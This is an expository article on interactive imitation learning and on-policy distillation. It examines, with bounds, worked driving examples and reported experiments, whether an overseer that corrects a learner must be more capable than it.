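# Whether an overseer must be more capable than the learner it corrects

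## How a learner is corrected while it acts

Interactive imitation learning is a way of training a computer program, the learner, to carry out a task that requires many successive decisions, such as steering a car or writing a long text. The learner acts, an overseer (a person or a second program) corrects what it does, and the corrections become training data for the learner's next version. Many papers call the learner the student or the novice, and the overseer the expert or the teacher. Much of the early work concerned games and robots. Developers of language models now use a closely related method called on-policy distillation. Fu, Huang and colleagues find it, or variants of it, in recent public reports on the model families Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5.

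Most methods of this kind assume that the overseer performs the task well, and usually better than the learner. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* that obtaining a well-performing overseer can be slow or even impossible for tasks such as driving or moving objects with a robot arm. The assumption is also vague, because an overseer can be better than the learner in some respects but not others.

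### The basic terms, on one drive

When a car catches up with a slow van on a country road, the state is everything relevant to the driver's next decision, including the positions and speeds of both vehicles, the bend ahead and the oncoming lane. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. In this state, a cautious policy might assign a 75% probability to staying behind the van and 25% to overtaking.

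Comparing policies requires a score. In this invented example, arriving earns 100 points, each minute on the road subtracts one, and the risk of a crash is ignored. The return, J, is a policy's expected total score over the whole journey. The value Q of an action is the expected return from this moment on if the driver takes that action and a given policy drives afterwards. If staying behind the van leaves 20 minutes to go and overtaking leaves 12, then Q is 80 for staying and 88 for overtaking. The value V of the state is the average of the actions' Q values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each. This policy stays three quarters of the time and overtakes one quarter of the time, so V is 82. The advantage, A = Q − V, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, which gives +6 for overtaking and −2 for staying.

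An action's value depends on which policy drives afterwards. The figure of 88 applies if the driver completes the manoeuvre. If the policy instead brakes halfway and drops back behind the van, the same first action on the same road might be worth 79. An overseer that calculates Q for its own driving can therefore mark down a move that the learner would have completed well.

Xue and colleagues use these definitions but add a discount factor, so that later rewards count for less. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), who introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, count costs instead of rewards, so their J falls as the driving improves. Reversing the sign of J turns it into a return.

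### What recorded driving leaves out

The simplest way to learn from an overseer is behaviour cloning. The overseer performs the task while a recorder stores each state and the action taken in it. Supervised training then fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, so nobody has to define a reward.

A recording of the overseer's driving contains only the states that this driving reaches. One example in Ross and colleagues is the racing game Super Tux Kart, in which a program has to steer along a track floating in space, using the image on the screen. A person supplies the correct steering. A good driver's laps are all much alike, and the kart is rarely in trouble. The learner copies this driving well but not perfectly, takes one bend slightly wide, and sees an image from nearer the edge than any in the recording. Because the recording has no correct steering for that image, the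 learner's next action is partly a guess, which may take the kart somewhere even less familiar. Further laps by the same driver help little, since they show the same stretch of track from the same positions.

The second game, Super Mario Bros., has a simpler version of the same gap. The overseer is a planning program that always jumps over obstacles from a distance. Its recordings never show Mario standing right against an obstacle, so a learner that ends up there has no example of how to get out.

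Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift, or exposure bias when the task is writing text. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes how, for a robot hand, small errors in the approach, the finger contact or the position of the object change what the robot observes next and carry it away from the states in its training data. This can happen even when the overseer has the skill to correct such errors. The person at the joystick could probably have steered back from the edge of the track, but never had to during the recording.

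### The DAgger loop

In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the learner acts and the overseer labels the states that result. Ross and colleagues write the algorithm as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy at all for the learner.
2. In each round, form a mixed driver. At every step a weighted coin decides who acts: with probability β the overseer, otherwise the current learner.
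3. Let the mixed driver run for a fixed number of steps, several times if need be, and keep every state it visits. This is the rollout.
4. Ask the overseer what it would do in each of those states, and store the state together with that answer. In the racing game an answer is a joystick position between −1 and 1.
5. Add the new pairs to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next learner on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning, and go back to step 2.
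7. After the last round, keep whichever of the learners did best in a validation test.

β is usually 1 in the first round, which makes that round behaviour cloning. After that it can drop straight to zero or shrink by a constant factor each round; the theory only requires that its average over the rounds tend to zero. The overseer may still act after the first round because early learners make many mistakes and would fill the dataset with states that a better learner never visits. If β halves each round and a lap yields 1,000 images, then in the third round the learner steers for about 750 of them and the overseer for about 250. The overseer labels all 1,000, which brings the dataset to 3,000 pairs.

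Keeping the old pairs means each new learner is the one that best fits all the data so far, including data from earlier learners' mistakes. Ross and colleagues give a guarantee for the procedure about how well the final policy performs relative to the overseer.

In step 4, the overseer must name an action in every state that comes up, including states its own driving would never have reached. The dataset leaves out the learner's action, and the overseer never compares that action with its own, so retraining replaces the learner's choice even where it was better.

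Many later versions of DAgger no longer use a coin flip to decide who acts. In human-gated DAgger, a person watches and decides when to take control. This takeover is called an intervention, and the rule for when it happens is called the gating rule, whether a person or a program applies it. The robot-hand system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* works this way and also lets the operator rewind. A buffer holds the last five seconds of the robot's state, so an operator who expects a failure can return the robot to a point in that window and begin the correction before the error has grown.

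### The same loop in text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. In *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020) treat this as a sequence of decisions. The state is the partial text, the action is the next token, and each action adds its token to the text. Training a small model on a large model's finished outputs is then behaviour cloning, and it leaves the same gap. If the small model makes a mistake in line three of a proof, it has to continue from text that the large model would not have written.

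On-policy distillation trains a language model on its own outputs, using the token probabilities of a second model, the overseer, to correct it at each step. The learner writes an answer. For every position in that answer, the overseer computes the probabilities it would give to the next token, given the learner's exact words up to that point. Training then moves the learner's probabilities towards the overseer's. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) explicitly derives the method from imitation learning with an interactive expert, and the method closely corresponds to DAgger.

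| | DAgger on the road | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| State | what the driver can observe | the prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | a steering position | the next token |
| Rollout | the learner drives, the overseer at times | the learner writes an answer |
| Label | the overseer's action in each visited state | the overseer's probabilities after each prefix |
| Data | all rounds so far | typically the current batch |
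| Retraining | predict the overseer's actions | come closer to the overseer's probabilities |

The methods differ mostly in how much computation they need. Lin and colleagues replace the data in each batch instead of aggregating them, because a growing dataset makes each round take more computation than the last. They also choose at random, once per text, between a text from a fixed collection and one by the learner, so the overseer only has to score texts during training, not write them. In the version by Agarwal and colleagues, a number λ sets the share of learner-written texts, and λ = 1 is the pure case, in which the learner writes every text. Texts by an earlier version of the learner are a poorer substitute for new ones. Song and Zheng (2026) observe in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that rescoring such texts updates the labels but leaves the states out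 of date.

One common form of correction needs only two numbers per token: the probability the overseer gives to the token the learner wrote, and the probability the learner gave it. The signal is the logarithm of the first divided by the second. If the learner wrote a token with probability 0.5 and the overseer gives it 0.05, the signal is log 0.1, about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the overseer gives it 0.8, the signal is about +0.5, and training makes the token more likely. Both *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026), which trains a driving planner this way as a baseline, and *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, call this quantity an advantage. It differs from the usual advantage in reinforcement learning, Q − V, because it compares only these two probabilities and includes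 no task reward.

In an example from a Thinking Machines Lab post, a puzzle asks about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the right answer is zero because they melt. The learner treats it as arithmetic and gets it wrong. The overseer, a larger model that solves the puzzle, assigns low probability to the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning, so those tokens receive the largest penalties. The wrong final answer receives no penalty because it is predictable from the reasoning before it. The post, which names DAgger as an inspiration, compares this method to a chess coach grading each of a pupil's moves, and behaviour cloning to watching a grandmaster play from positions that a beginner never reaches.

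*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to the 2011 algorithm to train language models that work through many steps with tools. An action is now a whole turn, including its reasoning and tool call, and the state is the task plus everything done and observed so far. In each turn, either the learner or the overseer acts, chosen at random with a probability set by β, and the overseer labels every turn regardless of which one acted. Since these labels are ordinary text, the overseer can be a closed commercial model that does not reveal its token probabilities.

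### Four senses of "more capable"

In the most familiar sense, the overseer is more capable than the learner if it earns a higher return, J, on the whole task. This can be tested by having each drive the route alone many times and comparing their J.

However, a correction happens in a particular state that the learner's own actions produced. The overseer needs a better action than the learner's in that state, and Lin and colleagues make this the condition for their method. A high return does not ensure it, because an overseer earns its return in states that it reaches itself. Song and Zheng warn that a capable overseer can mislead after a faulty prefix. A model that solves a problem well from the start may have little to offer partway through a learner's flawed attempt.

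Being better at judging someone else's actions is another separate ability. Xue and colleagues remark that Usain Bolt's coach need not outrun him. The coach can see that a start was slow or a stride too long without being able to do better. Some training methods use only this ability. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes a method called RLIF in which the learner receives a negative reward at the moment the overseer takes over. The learner finds out that the overseer disliked where things were going, and the overseer's actions after taking over need not be close to the best ones. On-policy distillation, by contrast, does not separate judging from acting, because it grades each token by comparing the overseer's own probability of writing it with the learner's.

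Lastly, the overseer may have more information or more time than the learner. In Ross and colleagues' work on Super Mario Bros., the overseer is a planner that reads the game's internal state and simulates the consequences of its moves, while the learner has only features of the image. Information that is available to the overseer in training but not to the learner in use is called privileged information. It can fully substitute for greater ability. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the overseer and the learner are the same language model, and the overseer's only advantage is that its prompt includes a reference solution to the problem.

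The car behind the van shows that an overseer can choose worse actions than the learner and still help correct it. Xue and colleagues use a bold learner that wants to overtake and a cautious overseer that would rather follow. Suppose the learner always overtakes here and does it cleanly, so that its expected return from this state is 88, against 82 for the overseer. If the overseer supplies DAgger labels, three in four of them are "stay behind", and a learner that reproduces them faithfully falls from 88 to 82. But the same overseer may see that the oncoming lane is clear and that the manoeuvre will succeed, in which case it could approve an action it would seldom take itself. It may also know better than the learner how to steer if the car skids on ice. Even a passenger who cannot drive, but can see past the van, may have the one fact the decision depends on.

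Whether an overseer who is worse at the task can still correct the learner depends on the form of the correction, which can be an action, an estimate of value, a takeover, a probability for each token, a verdict or a veto. Usain Bolt's coach, for example, would do badly if he had to correct Bolt by finishing the race for him. For each form, the question is which of four advantages over the learner the overseer must have: a higher return, a better action in the current state, better judgement, or more information and time.

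## Copying the overseer's actions

Behaviour cloning and DAgger both train the learner to choose the overseer's actions, so their guarantees compare the learner's return with the overseer's. The guarantees don't require a good overseer, but a poor one sets a low standard for the learner. Foster, Block and Misra stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the overseer in this kind of analysis can be any policy, not necessarily the best one.

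### What an error costs in behaviour cloning

Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, so that no policy can earn more than T. Let ε be the learner's error rate, meaning the share of steps on which it picks a different action from the overseer. For behaviour cloning, ε refers to the states that the overseer's own driving reaches. Converted to returns, the bound that Ross and colleagues give reads:

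J(learner) ≥ J(overseer) − T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which an error can happen. The other comes from how much reward each error can lose. After a single wrong action, the learner may be in states it has never seen, and in the worst case it earns no reward for the rest of the task.

Something close to the worst case can happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence. In training, the program receives the correct previous output, but in use it receives its own, so after one error the following outputs stay wrong until a second error reverses the first. With an error rate of 1% and 100 outputs, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if errors did not carry forward.

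### What DAgger guarantees

DAgger collects labels in the states that the learner itself reaches, so ε can now refer to those states. The guarantee needs one more quantity, u, which is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the overseer takes over immediately afterwards and drives to the end. In the notation of values, u is an upper limit on Q(overseer's action) − Q(any other action), in every state the learner reaches, where both Q values assume that the overseer continues. The result, Theorem 2.2 in Ross and colleagues, is:

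J(learner) ≥ J(overseer) − uTε

The proof replaces the overseer by the learner one step at a time. Imagine a row of drivers. Driver 0 is the overseer from start to finish. Driver 1 lets the learner take the first step and the overseer all the others, driver 2 hands over after two steps, and so on up to driver T, which is the learner alone. The whole gap between overseer and learner is then the sum of the T small gaps between neighbours in the row:

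J(overseer) − J(learner) = [J(driver 0) − J(driver 1)] + … + [J(driver T−1) − J(driver T)]

The learner takes the first four steps for both driver 4 and driver 5, so they reach step five in the same states, equally often. At step five, driver 4 takes the overseer's action and driver 5 takes the learner's. The overseer drives for both from step six onwards. Their returns can differ only if the two actions at step five differ, and then by at most u. If the learner disagrees with the overseer at step five with probability ε₅, the gap between their expected returns is at most uε₅. The same reasoning holds for every pair of consecutive drivers, and since ε is the average of the error rates at the T steps, the gaps add up to at most uTε.

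How large u is depends on the task as well as on the overseer. If a kart drifts towards the edge of the track and the driver can bring it back within a few steps, u is small and does not grow with T. Even a fall does little harm in the racing game, because the game puts the kart back in the middle of the track. On a mountain road, a fall would lose all the reward still to be earned, so u could be as large as T, and the bound would be no better than the one for cloning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *How to Guide Your Learner* that tasks with serious risks often fail to meet the condition for this reason. By contrast, *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) treats writing code over several attempts as recoverable in one step, with u at most 1, because a good enough overseer can write a correct program next time however bad the last attempt was.

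The value of u is informative only alongside J(overseer), because a small u does not by itself show that the overseer is capable. An overseer that gets zero return from every state has a u of zero, since no action can lower that return, and the theorem then guarantees the learner a return of at least zero.

Theorem 2.2 starts from a learner that already has a low error rate in its own states. DAgger's procedure is a way of finding one. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a repeated game: in each round the learner commits to a policy, then discovers how often that policy disagrees with the overseer in the states it reached. A no-regret method is one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight, and retraining on all the data so far is such a method under suitable conditions on the loss. Their Theorem 3.2 follows. After a number of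 rounds of the order of uT, leaving aside logarithmic factors, at least one of the learners satisfies

J(learner) ≥ J(overseer) − uTε − O(1)

where ε is now the loss of the best policy available to the learner, over the states from all rounds, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The theorem assumes unlimited sample runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the version that Ross and colleagues prove needs a number of rounds of the order of u²T².

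*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) separates two sources of error in the guarantee. The first is regret, which shrinks with more rounds. The second is that the learner's class of policies may contain none that matches the overseer, which more rounds cannot fix. The kart's learner, for example, was a linear formula applied to an image of 25 by 19 pixels, while the person who supplied the steering saw the full screen.

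The bounds can be far apart. With T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 2 and an overseer whose return is 80, DAgger's lower bound on the learner's return, leaving out the constant, is 80 − 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 78. For cloning with the same error rate, the lower bound is 80 − 10,000 × 0.01 = −20, which is uninformative because no policy can earn less than zero here.

Now suppose the learner already earns 90 before the overseer arrives. A guarantee of at least 78 does not help it. Better training makes the learner act more like the overseer, and a perfect copy (ε = 0) earns exactly 80. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes this as part of the design, since imitation does not in general aim to outperform the expert. Later sections give measured cases, including DAgger's scores with poor overseers and a language model that performed worse after learning from a weaker teacher.

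### How wide the gap between the methods really is

The T² in the cloning bound was long the main theoretical argument for having an overseer available during training. Foster and colleagues show that this argument is weaker than it looked. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving low probability to the overseer's recorded action. If the overseer always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner's class contains the overseer's policy, the shortfall is at most a constant times R·log|Π|/n, where n is the number of recorded runs, R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. With rewards of up to 1 per step, R equals T, so the shortfall grows with T rather than T², provided that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all current systems do.

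This is consistent with the older bound, which was tight for a given ε. Foster and colleagues count whole runs instead of steps. Until their first disagreement, the learner and overseer are in the same states and earn the same rewards, so the loss is at most R times the probability that a run contains any disagreement. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, that probability can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. If each run has one error, every run contains a disagreement and the limit on the loss is 100. If the learner disagrees on every step of one run in a hundred and nowhere else, the limit is 1. The logarithmic loss directly controls this probability.

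They also prove that under these conditions no method, with or without a live overseer, can improve on this dependence on T for every problem, even when u is 1. DAgger's remaining advantage is in cases their conditions exclude, and they give the example of a learner that cannot represent the overseer's policy. The linear kart controller was plausibly such a learner. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, training it on more recorded laps did not reduce its falls, but the version trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The difference was small in a handwriting task where only one input, the previous letter, depended on the learner's own output, with cloning recognising 83.6% of characters and DAgger 85.5%.

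The dispute has little bearing on how capable the overseer must be. Both sides measure success by how close the learner's return is to the overseer's, and they disagree about how many labels the learner needs to reach it.

### When a single correction helps

For a learner with a return of 90, whether a given correction improves its performance matters more than how well the overseer would have done on the whole task.

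Suppose the overseer's action replaces the learner's in some states only, and the learner acts as before in all others. Call the result the corrected policy. The row of drivers works again, this time with the corrected policy taking the first steps and the old learner finishing the task. Two neighbours in the row differ at one step. If the state at that step is one of the uncorrected ones, they take the same action and the gap is zero. If it is a corrected one, the gap is the value of the overseer's action minus the value of what the learner would have done, with the learner continuing in both cases. That difference is the advantage A of the overseer's action, measured against the learner's own policy. Adding up the steps gives an exact result:

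J(corrected) − J(learner) = the expected sum of A over the corrected states that the corrected policy visits

This is a form of the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces to work by Howard in 1960 and by Kakade and Langford in 2002. *UOPD* (2026) applies it to language models on multi-turn tasks. A teacher model acts only in turns that an uncertainty rule selects. If the teacher's actions have an average advantage of at least γ in those turns, the return rises by at least γ per intervention. Because the condition is on the average, some corrections may do harm.

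The bounds for DAgger value each action as if the overseer will finish the task after it. So does the rule that Liu and colleagues propose, under which the overseer acts only where its action beats the learner's by more than a threshold. This measure is sensible if the learner will end up driving like the overseer, but it can mislead if the learner takes over again one step later. Behind the van, staying put was worth 80, and overtaking was worth 88 if completed but 79 if broken off. An overseer who would complete the manoeuvre therefore counts the correction "overtake" as a gain of 8, but a learner that pulls out in response and then breaks off is worse off by 1.

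The formula also assumes that the learner's behavior changes only in the corrected states. Retraining a neural network on a few corrections will usually change its behavior slightly in other states too, which can make it better or worse there.

### A ten-step example

An invented task shows how the local condition and the overall comparison can give different results. It has ten steps, each worth 1 point if it succeeds, and an action in one step doesn't affect the others. On the eight routine steps, the learner succeeds 95% of the time and the overseer 85%. On the two unusual steps, the learner succeeds 50% of the time and the overseer 80%.

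| Who decides | Eight routine steps | Two unusual steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 7.6 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Overseer alone | 6.8 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Learner copying the overseer everywhere | 6.8 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Learner corrected on the unusual steps only | 7.6 | 1.6 | 9.2 |

An overseer that is worse than the learner at the task as a whole can still raise the learner's return above what either achieves alone. In this example, the overseer's advantage over the learner is +0.3 on each unusual step and −0.1 on each routine one. Correcting only the unusual steps raises the learner's return by 0.6 in total. Correcting the routine steps as well loses 0.8, which leaves the return 0.2 lower than with no corrections.

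A higher return is not enough either. Another overseer might succeed on 99% of routine steps and 40% of unusual ones, for a return of 8.72 compared with the learner's 8.6. But if people call on it only for unusual steps, which is when they would naturally ask for help, the learner's return falls to 8.4.

The gain in the last row of the table also depends on someone knowing which steps are unusual. The learner would still come out ahead if the first overseer wrongly corrected up to five routine steps along with the two unusual ones, but a sixth would cancel the gain. DAgger in its original form does not benefit from this margin, because it corrects routine and unusual steps alike. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, makes the related point that adding corrections to the dataset helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

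### Averaging over the overseer's mistakes

The third row of the table assumes that the learner copies the overseer's failures along with its successes, which is not always true. Suppose a routine step offers two actions, and the overseer picks the right one 85% of the time, with random and independent mistakes. If the overseer labels the same kind of state five times, the majority label is right about 97% of the time. A learner that always chooses the most common label would then beat both the overseer and the original learner's 95%. With three labels, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

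If the overseer instead has a fixed misconception about 15% of the states and is right about the rest, every label for one of those states repeats the same mistake. The learner stays at 85% accuracy whether it gets five labels per state or five hundred.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out when a model can outperform all the people whose behaviour it imitates. They first prove that it cannot if it reproduces that behaviour exactly. Such a model chooses each action as often as the people did on average, so its average reward equals theirs, which is never above that of the best person. To do better, the model has to favour its most probable choices more strongly, which a language model does when its temperature setting is lowered. At temperature 1 it samples according to the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it nearly always takes the most probable option,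 which amounts to a majority vote among the people in the data. For a single expert who is right except for errors made uniformly at random, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model always outperforms the expert at a low enough temperature.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. Their models learned to predict the next move from records of games on the website Lichess, without any information about the players' ratings. The three models saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. At a temperature near zero, the first two reached a rating of around 1,500, but the third did not surpass the players it learned from. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. By the chess program Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.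 This fits the idea that weaker players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different places. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is something like a 1,500 player with random errors added, but that the same is not true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. The moves in the third model's data did vary less. The extra strength of the other two came from averaging over many people's errors, and the paper cautions that this is not evidence of new ideas that a human expert could not have had.

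Frequent errors can still cancel out if they are scattered enough. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts writing about a fictional world, gave each expert the correct version of only 20% of the facts, and fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on the texts. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 were spread over many different wrong answers. But real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and shared errors don't cancel out.

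In that case, it can help if each person supplies data mainly on what they know. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can surpass both only if, on the whole, each supplies more of the data where it is the better of the two. The ten-step example has the same structure. The corrected learner earns 9.2 because the overseer labels the unusual steps and the learner makes the choices on routine ones. Another approach is to estimate how good each demonstrator is, which *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) does with a scoring model. When the demonstrators' skill levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, its estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all of them lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to around 0.1 on most tasks, about as large as the levels themselves. A later training stage repaired many of the wrong labels that resulted, but the method seems to need some competent demonstrators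 in order to recognise the less competent ones.

In theory, a live overseer makes the most difference when the learner is averaging out the overseer's mistakes. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, study an overseer whose answers are noisy, and set the learner the goal of matching the overseer's most likely action in each state instead of its actual behaviour. They construct a task of T steps in which any method that relies on recordings alone needs on the order of 2^T recorded runs, or about a billion for 30 steps. As a rough illustration of why, an overseer who is right 85% of the time at each step gets through 50 steps without a mistake in about 3 runs out of 10,000, so recordings hardly ever show the states at the end of a faultless run. A learner that follows the most likely answer at each step can reach those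 states itself and ask the overseer what to do there. This result is compatible with that of Foster and colleagues, who require only that the learner match the reward a noisy overseer actually gets. Recordings may be enough for that even when surpassing the overseer would take far too many of them.

The method of Sekhari and colleagues requires the overseer's most likely action to stand out clearly from the alternatives, but only in states that an error-free version of the overseer would visit. They consider it too strong to require this everywhere, since a human driver knows what to do in familiar traffic but may well not know in a rare emergency caused by the learner. Their guarantee also measures the learner against the overseer's most likely action, which may not be the best one for the task, so where the overseer is usually wrong, the learner will be wrong more consistently than the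 overseer was.

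## Learning from estimated consequences instead of actions

DAgger counts every disagreement with the overseer as one error, however serious its consequences. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show how this can go wrong when a car drives beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the overseer's action is always "straight on", which is very easy to copy. A learner that drives off the cliff at once therefore agrees with the overseer at nearly every later step, and a method that only counts agreement may produce that policy. Ross and Bagnell instead label an action with the reward that follows it.

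### How AggreVaTe labels an action

Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), keeps DAgger's loop but needs a whole run of the task for each label.

1. Pick a step t at random.
2. Let the learner act from the start of the task until step t. As in DAgger, the overseer may take some of these steps in early rounds.
3. At step t, try an action, in the simplest version a random one.
4. Let the overseer take control and finish the task.
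5. Add up the reward from step t to the end, and store the total with the state, the time and the action.

The total is one sample of the action's Q value when the overseer drives afterwards. One simple way to retrain is to fit a formula that predicts the total from the state and the action, then have the new learner take the action with the highest prediction.

Under AggreVaTe, the overseer never has to name the action it would have taken at step t. On the country road, copying the cautious overseer made the bold learner worse. With AggreVaTe, the same overseer drives on after each action. The totals average 80 for staying and 88 for overtaking, so the learner keeps overtaking.

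### Why the best-valued action is at least as good

V is an average of the actions' Q values, so the highest Q value is at least V, and the best-valued action has an advantage of zero or more in every state. By the performance difference lemma from the previous section, a policy that always takes the best-valued action earns the overseer's return plus the expected sum of these advantages over the states it visits. That sum is never negative, and it is positive if the policy ever reaches a state where the overseer sometimes picks an action that is not among the best-valued.

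This argument works for a bad overseer as well as a good one. In practice, though, the overseer has to finish the task well enough for different actions to lead to different outcomes. If it fails from every state, every action gets the same label and the learner has no basis for choosing between them.

A trained learner only approximates the improved policy. Converted to returns, Ross and Bagnell's guarantee after many rounds with unlimited data is

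J(learner) ≥ J(overseer) − Tε

where ε is the value lost per step, on average, when the best policy available to the learner fails to take the best-valued action. DAgger's bound charges every disagreement at the worst-case price u, which in the earlier example was 2 and lowered the guarantee from the overseer's 80 to 78. If the average error there costs only 0.1, the new bound guarantees 79.9.

### An overseer can be too weak or too strong to finish for the learner

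Each label gives the value of an action if the overseer takes over straight afterwards and completes the task. For this reason, *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) describes AggreVaTe as generally limited to a one-step improvement on the overseer. The learner can improve on the overseer at every step, but the label for one step doesn't account for the learner's improvements at later steps.

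Suppose the main road is worth 80. A side road is worth 95 to a driver who turns left at a farm, but the overseer always drives straight past it, reaches a dead end and earns 60. The side road therefore gets the label 60, so the learner stays on the main road and never reaches the farm, where it could have learned that turning left is better.

An overseer with too much skill causes the opposite error. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, a short, narrow road runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The overseer can drive the narrow road safely, so the labels favour it. No policy available to the learner can stay on that road, so the learner eventually falls off, although it could have driven the longer one. An overseer as likely to fall as the learner would have steered it to the longer road.

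Both errors arise because the learner, not the overseer, will have to finish the task. Ross and Bagnell also propose an algorithm with the roles reversed, in which the overseer's driving supplies the starting states and the current learner finishes after the trial action. The labels then fit the learner's abilities, and the overseer contributes only a set of states worth reaching. The guarantee compares the learner with any policy in its class that visits states similar to the overseer's, but it weakens quickly as the states diverge.

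### LOLS: sharing the continuation

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) combines the two kinds of continuation in an algorithm called LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search). LOLS is designed for tasks such as parsing a sentence, where a program builds its answer through a series of decisions and the training data contain the correct answer. The learner makes the decisions up to some point, and the algorithm then tries every action available there. After each action, the overseer completes the answer with probability β; otherwise, the current learner does. An action's label is the difference between the score of its completed answer and the best score among the alternatives.

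The guarantee, converted to returns, has two parts:

β × [J(overseer) − J(learner)] + (1 − β) × [gain still available from changing single decisions, summed over the steps] ≤ Tδ

If the error term δ is small, the learner is either about as good as the overseer and nearly "locally optimal", meaning it has little to gain from changing any one decision, or already much better than the overseer. If it is much better, the first part is negative, so the second can be large.

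Chang and colleagues tested LOLS on dependency parsing, the task of finding each word's parent, the word it depends on in the sentence. The optimal overseer always moved towards the best parse still reachable. The suboptimal one made the right move when it was obvious and an arbitrary legal move otherwise, and the bad one always moved arbitrarily. The table gives the percentage of words that the trained learner attached to the correct parent. The learner chose the states in every case, and LOLS used β = 0.5.

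| Overseer | Overseer completes | LOLS: either completes | Learner completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

When only the overseer completed the parses, replacing the optimal overseer with the bad one lowered the learner's score by 14.9 points. With LOLS, the score fell by 1.1. The method in the last column does not use the overseer, so its three figures should be equal, and their spread of 0.7 gives a rough idea of the noise. The bad overseer therefore helped only modestly, since LOLS scored 89.4 with it and the learner reached about 87 without any overseer. The learner could do so well because the algorithm compared every completed parse with a correct one from the training data.

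Mixing can also be a disadvantage. In a second task, labelling each word's part of speech, the learner scored 95.6% when an optimal overseer completed the sentences and 94.1% with LOLS. Chang and colleagues did not try worse overseers on this task because a worse overseer would have made no difference. The score counts wrong labels, so any fixed way of labelling the remaining words adds the same amount to every option for the current word. An overseer that called every remaining word a noun would compare those options as accurately as a perfect overseer. The same is true of the ten-step example, where an action in one step has no effect on the others. The overseer's skill at finishing matters only to the extent that earlier actions change what later ones can achieve.

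Chang and colleagues construct a problem on which any algorithm that has a poor starting point and changes one decision at a time needs on the order of 2^T updates to become locally optimal.

### The gap in the LOLS guarantee

Chang and colleagues note that the error term δ in the guarantee does not always shrink to zero, even with unlimited data and a learner that can represent any policy. The labels average over two ways of finishing, and the best action on average may not be the best for either.

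Suppose a road forks. The left fork earns 10 if the overseer finishes and 4 if the learner does, while the right fork earns 4 if the overseer finishes and 10 if the learner does. With β = 0.5, both forks average 7, so the labels don't favor either one. The guarantee compares the learner with the average of the two best outcomes, which is 10, and the gap of 3 remains as long as the learner and the overseer continue so differently after the fork. A learner that goes left and finishes by itself earns 4.

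Cheng and colleagues conclude that LOLS cannot guarantee an average performance above the overseer's. Their own algorithm, LOKI (Locally Optimal search after K-step Imitation), avoids the conflict by doing the two kinds of training one after the other. The learner first copies the overseer's actions for K rounds, with K chosen at random from a set range. It then trains by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that makes an action more likely if it earns more reward than the learner's own average in that state. Cheng and colleagues prove that the result is almost as good as starting policy gradient from the overseer's policy, so the learner is no longer limited to the overseer's level.

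LOKI was tested on five simulated control tasks with partly trained overseers. In a two-legged walking task, a learner that only copied the overseer reached its level in about 15 rounds, then stopped improving. The overseer had needed 100 rounds of reinforcement learning to reach that level. LOKI improved as quickly as the copying learner, surpassed the overseer, and finished level with a learner that had started as an exact copy of the overseer.

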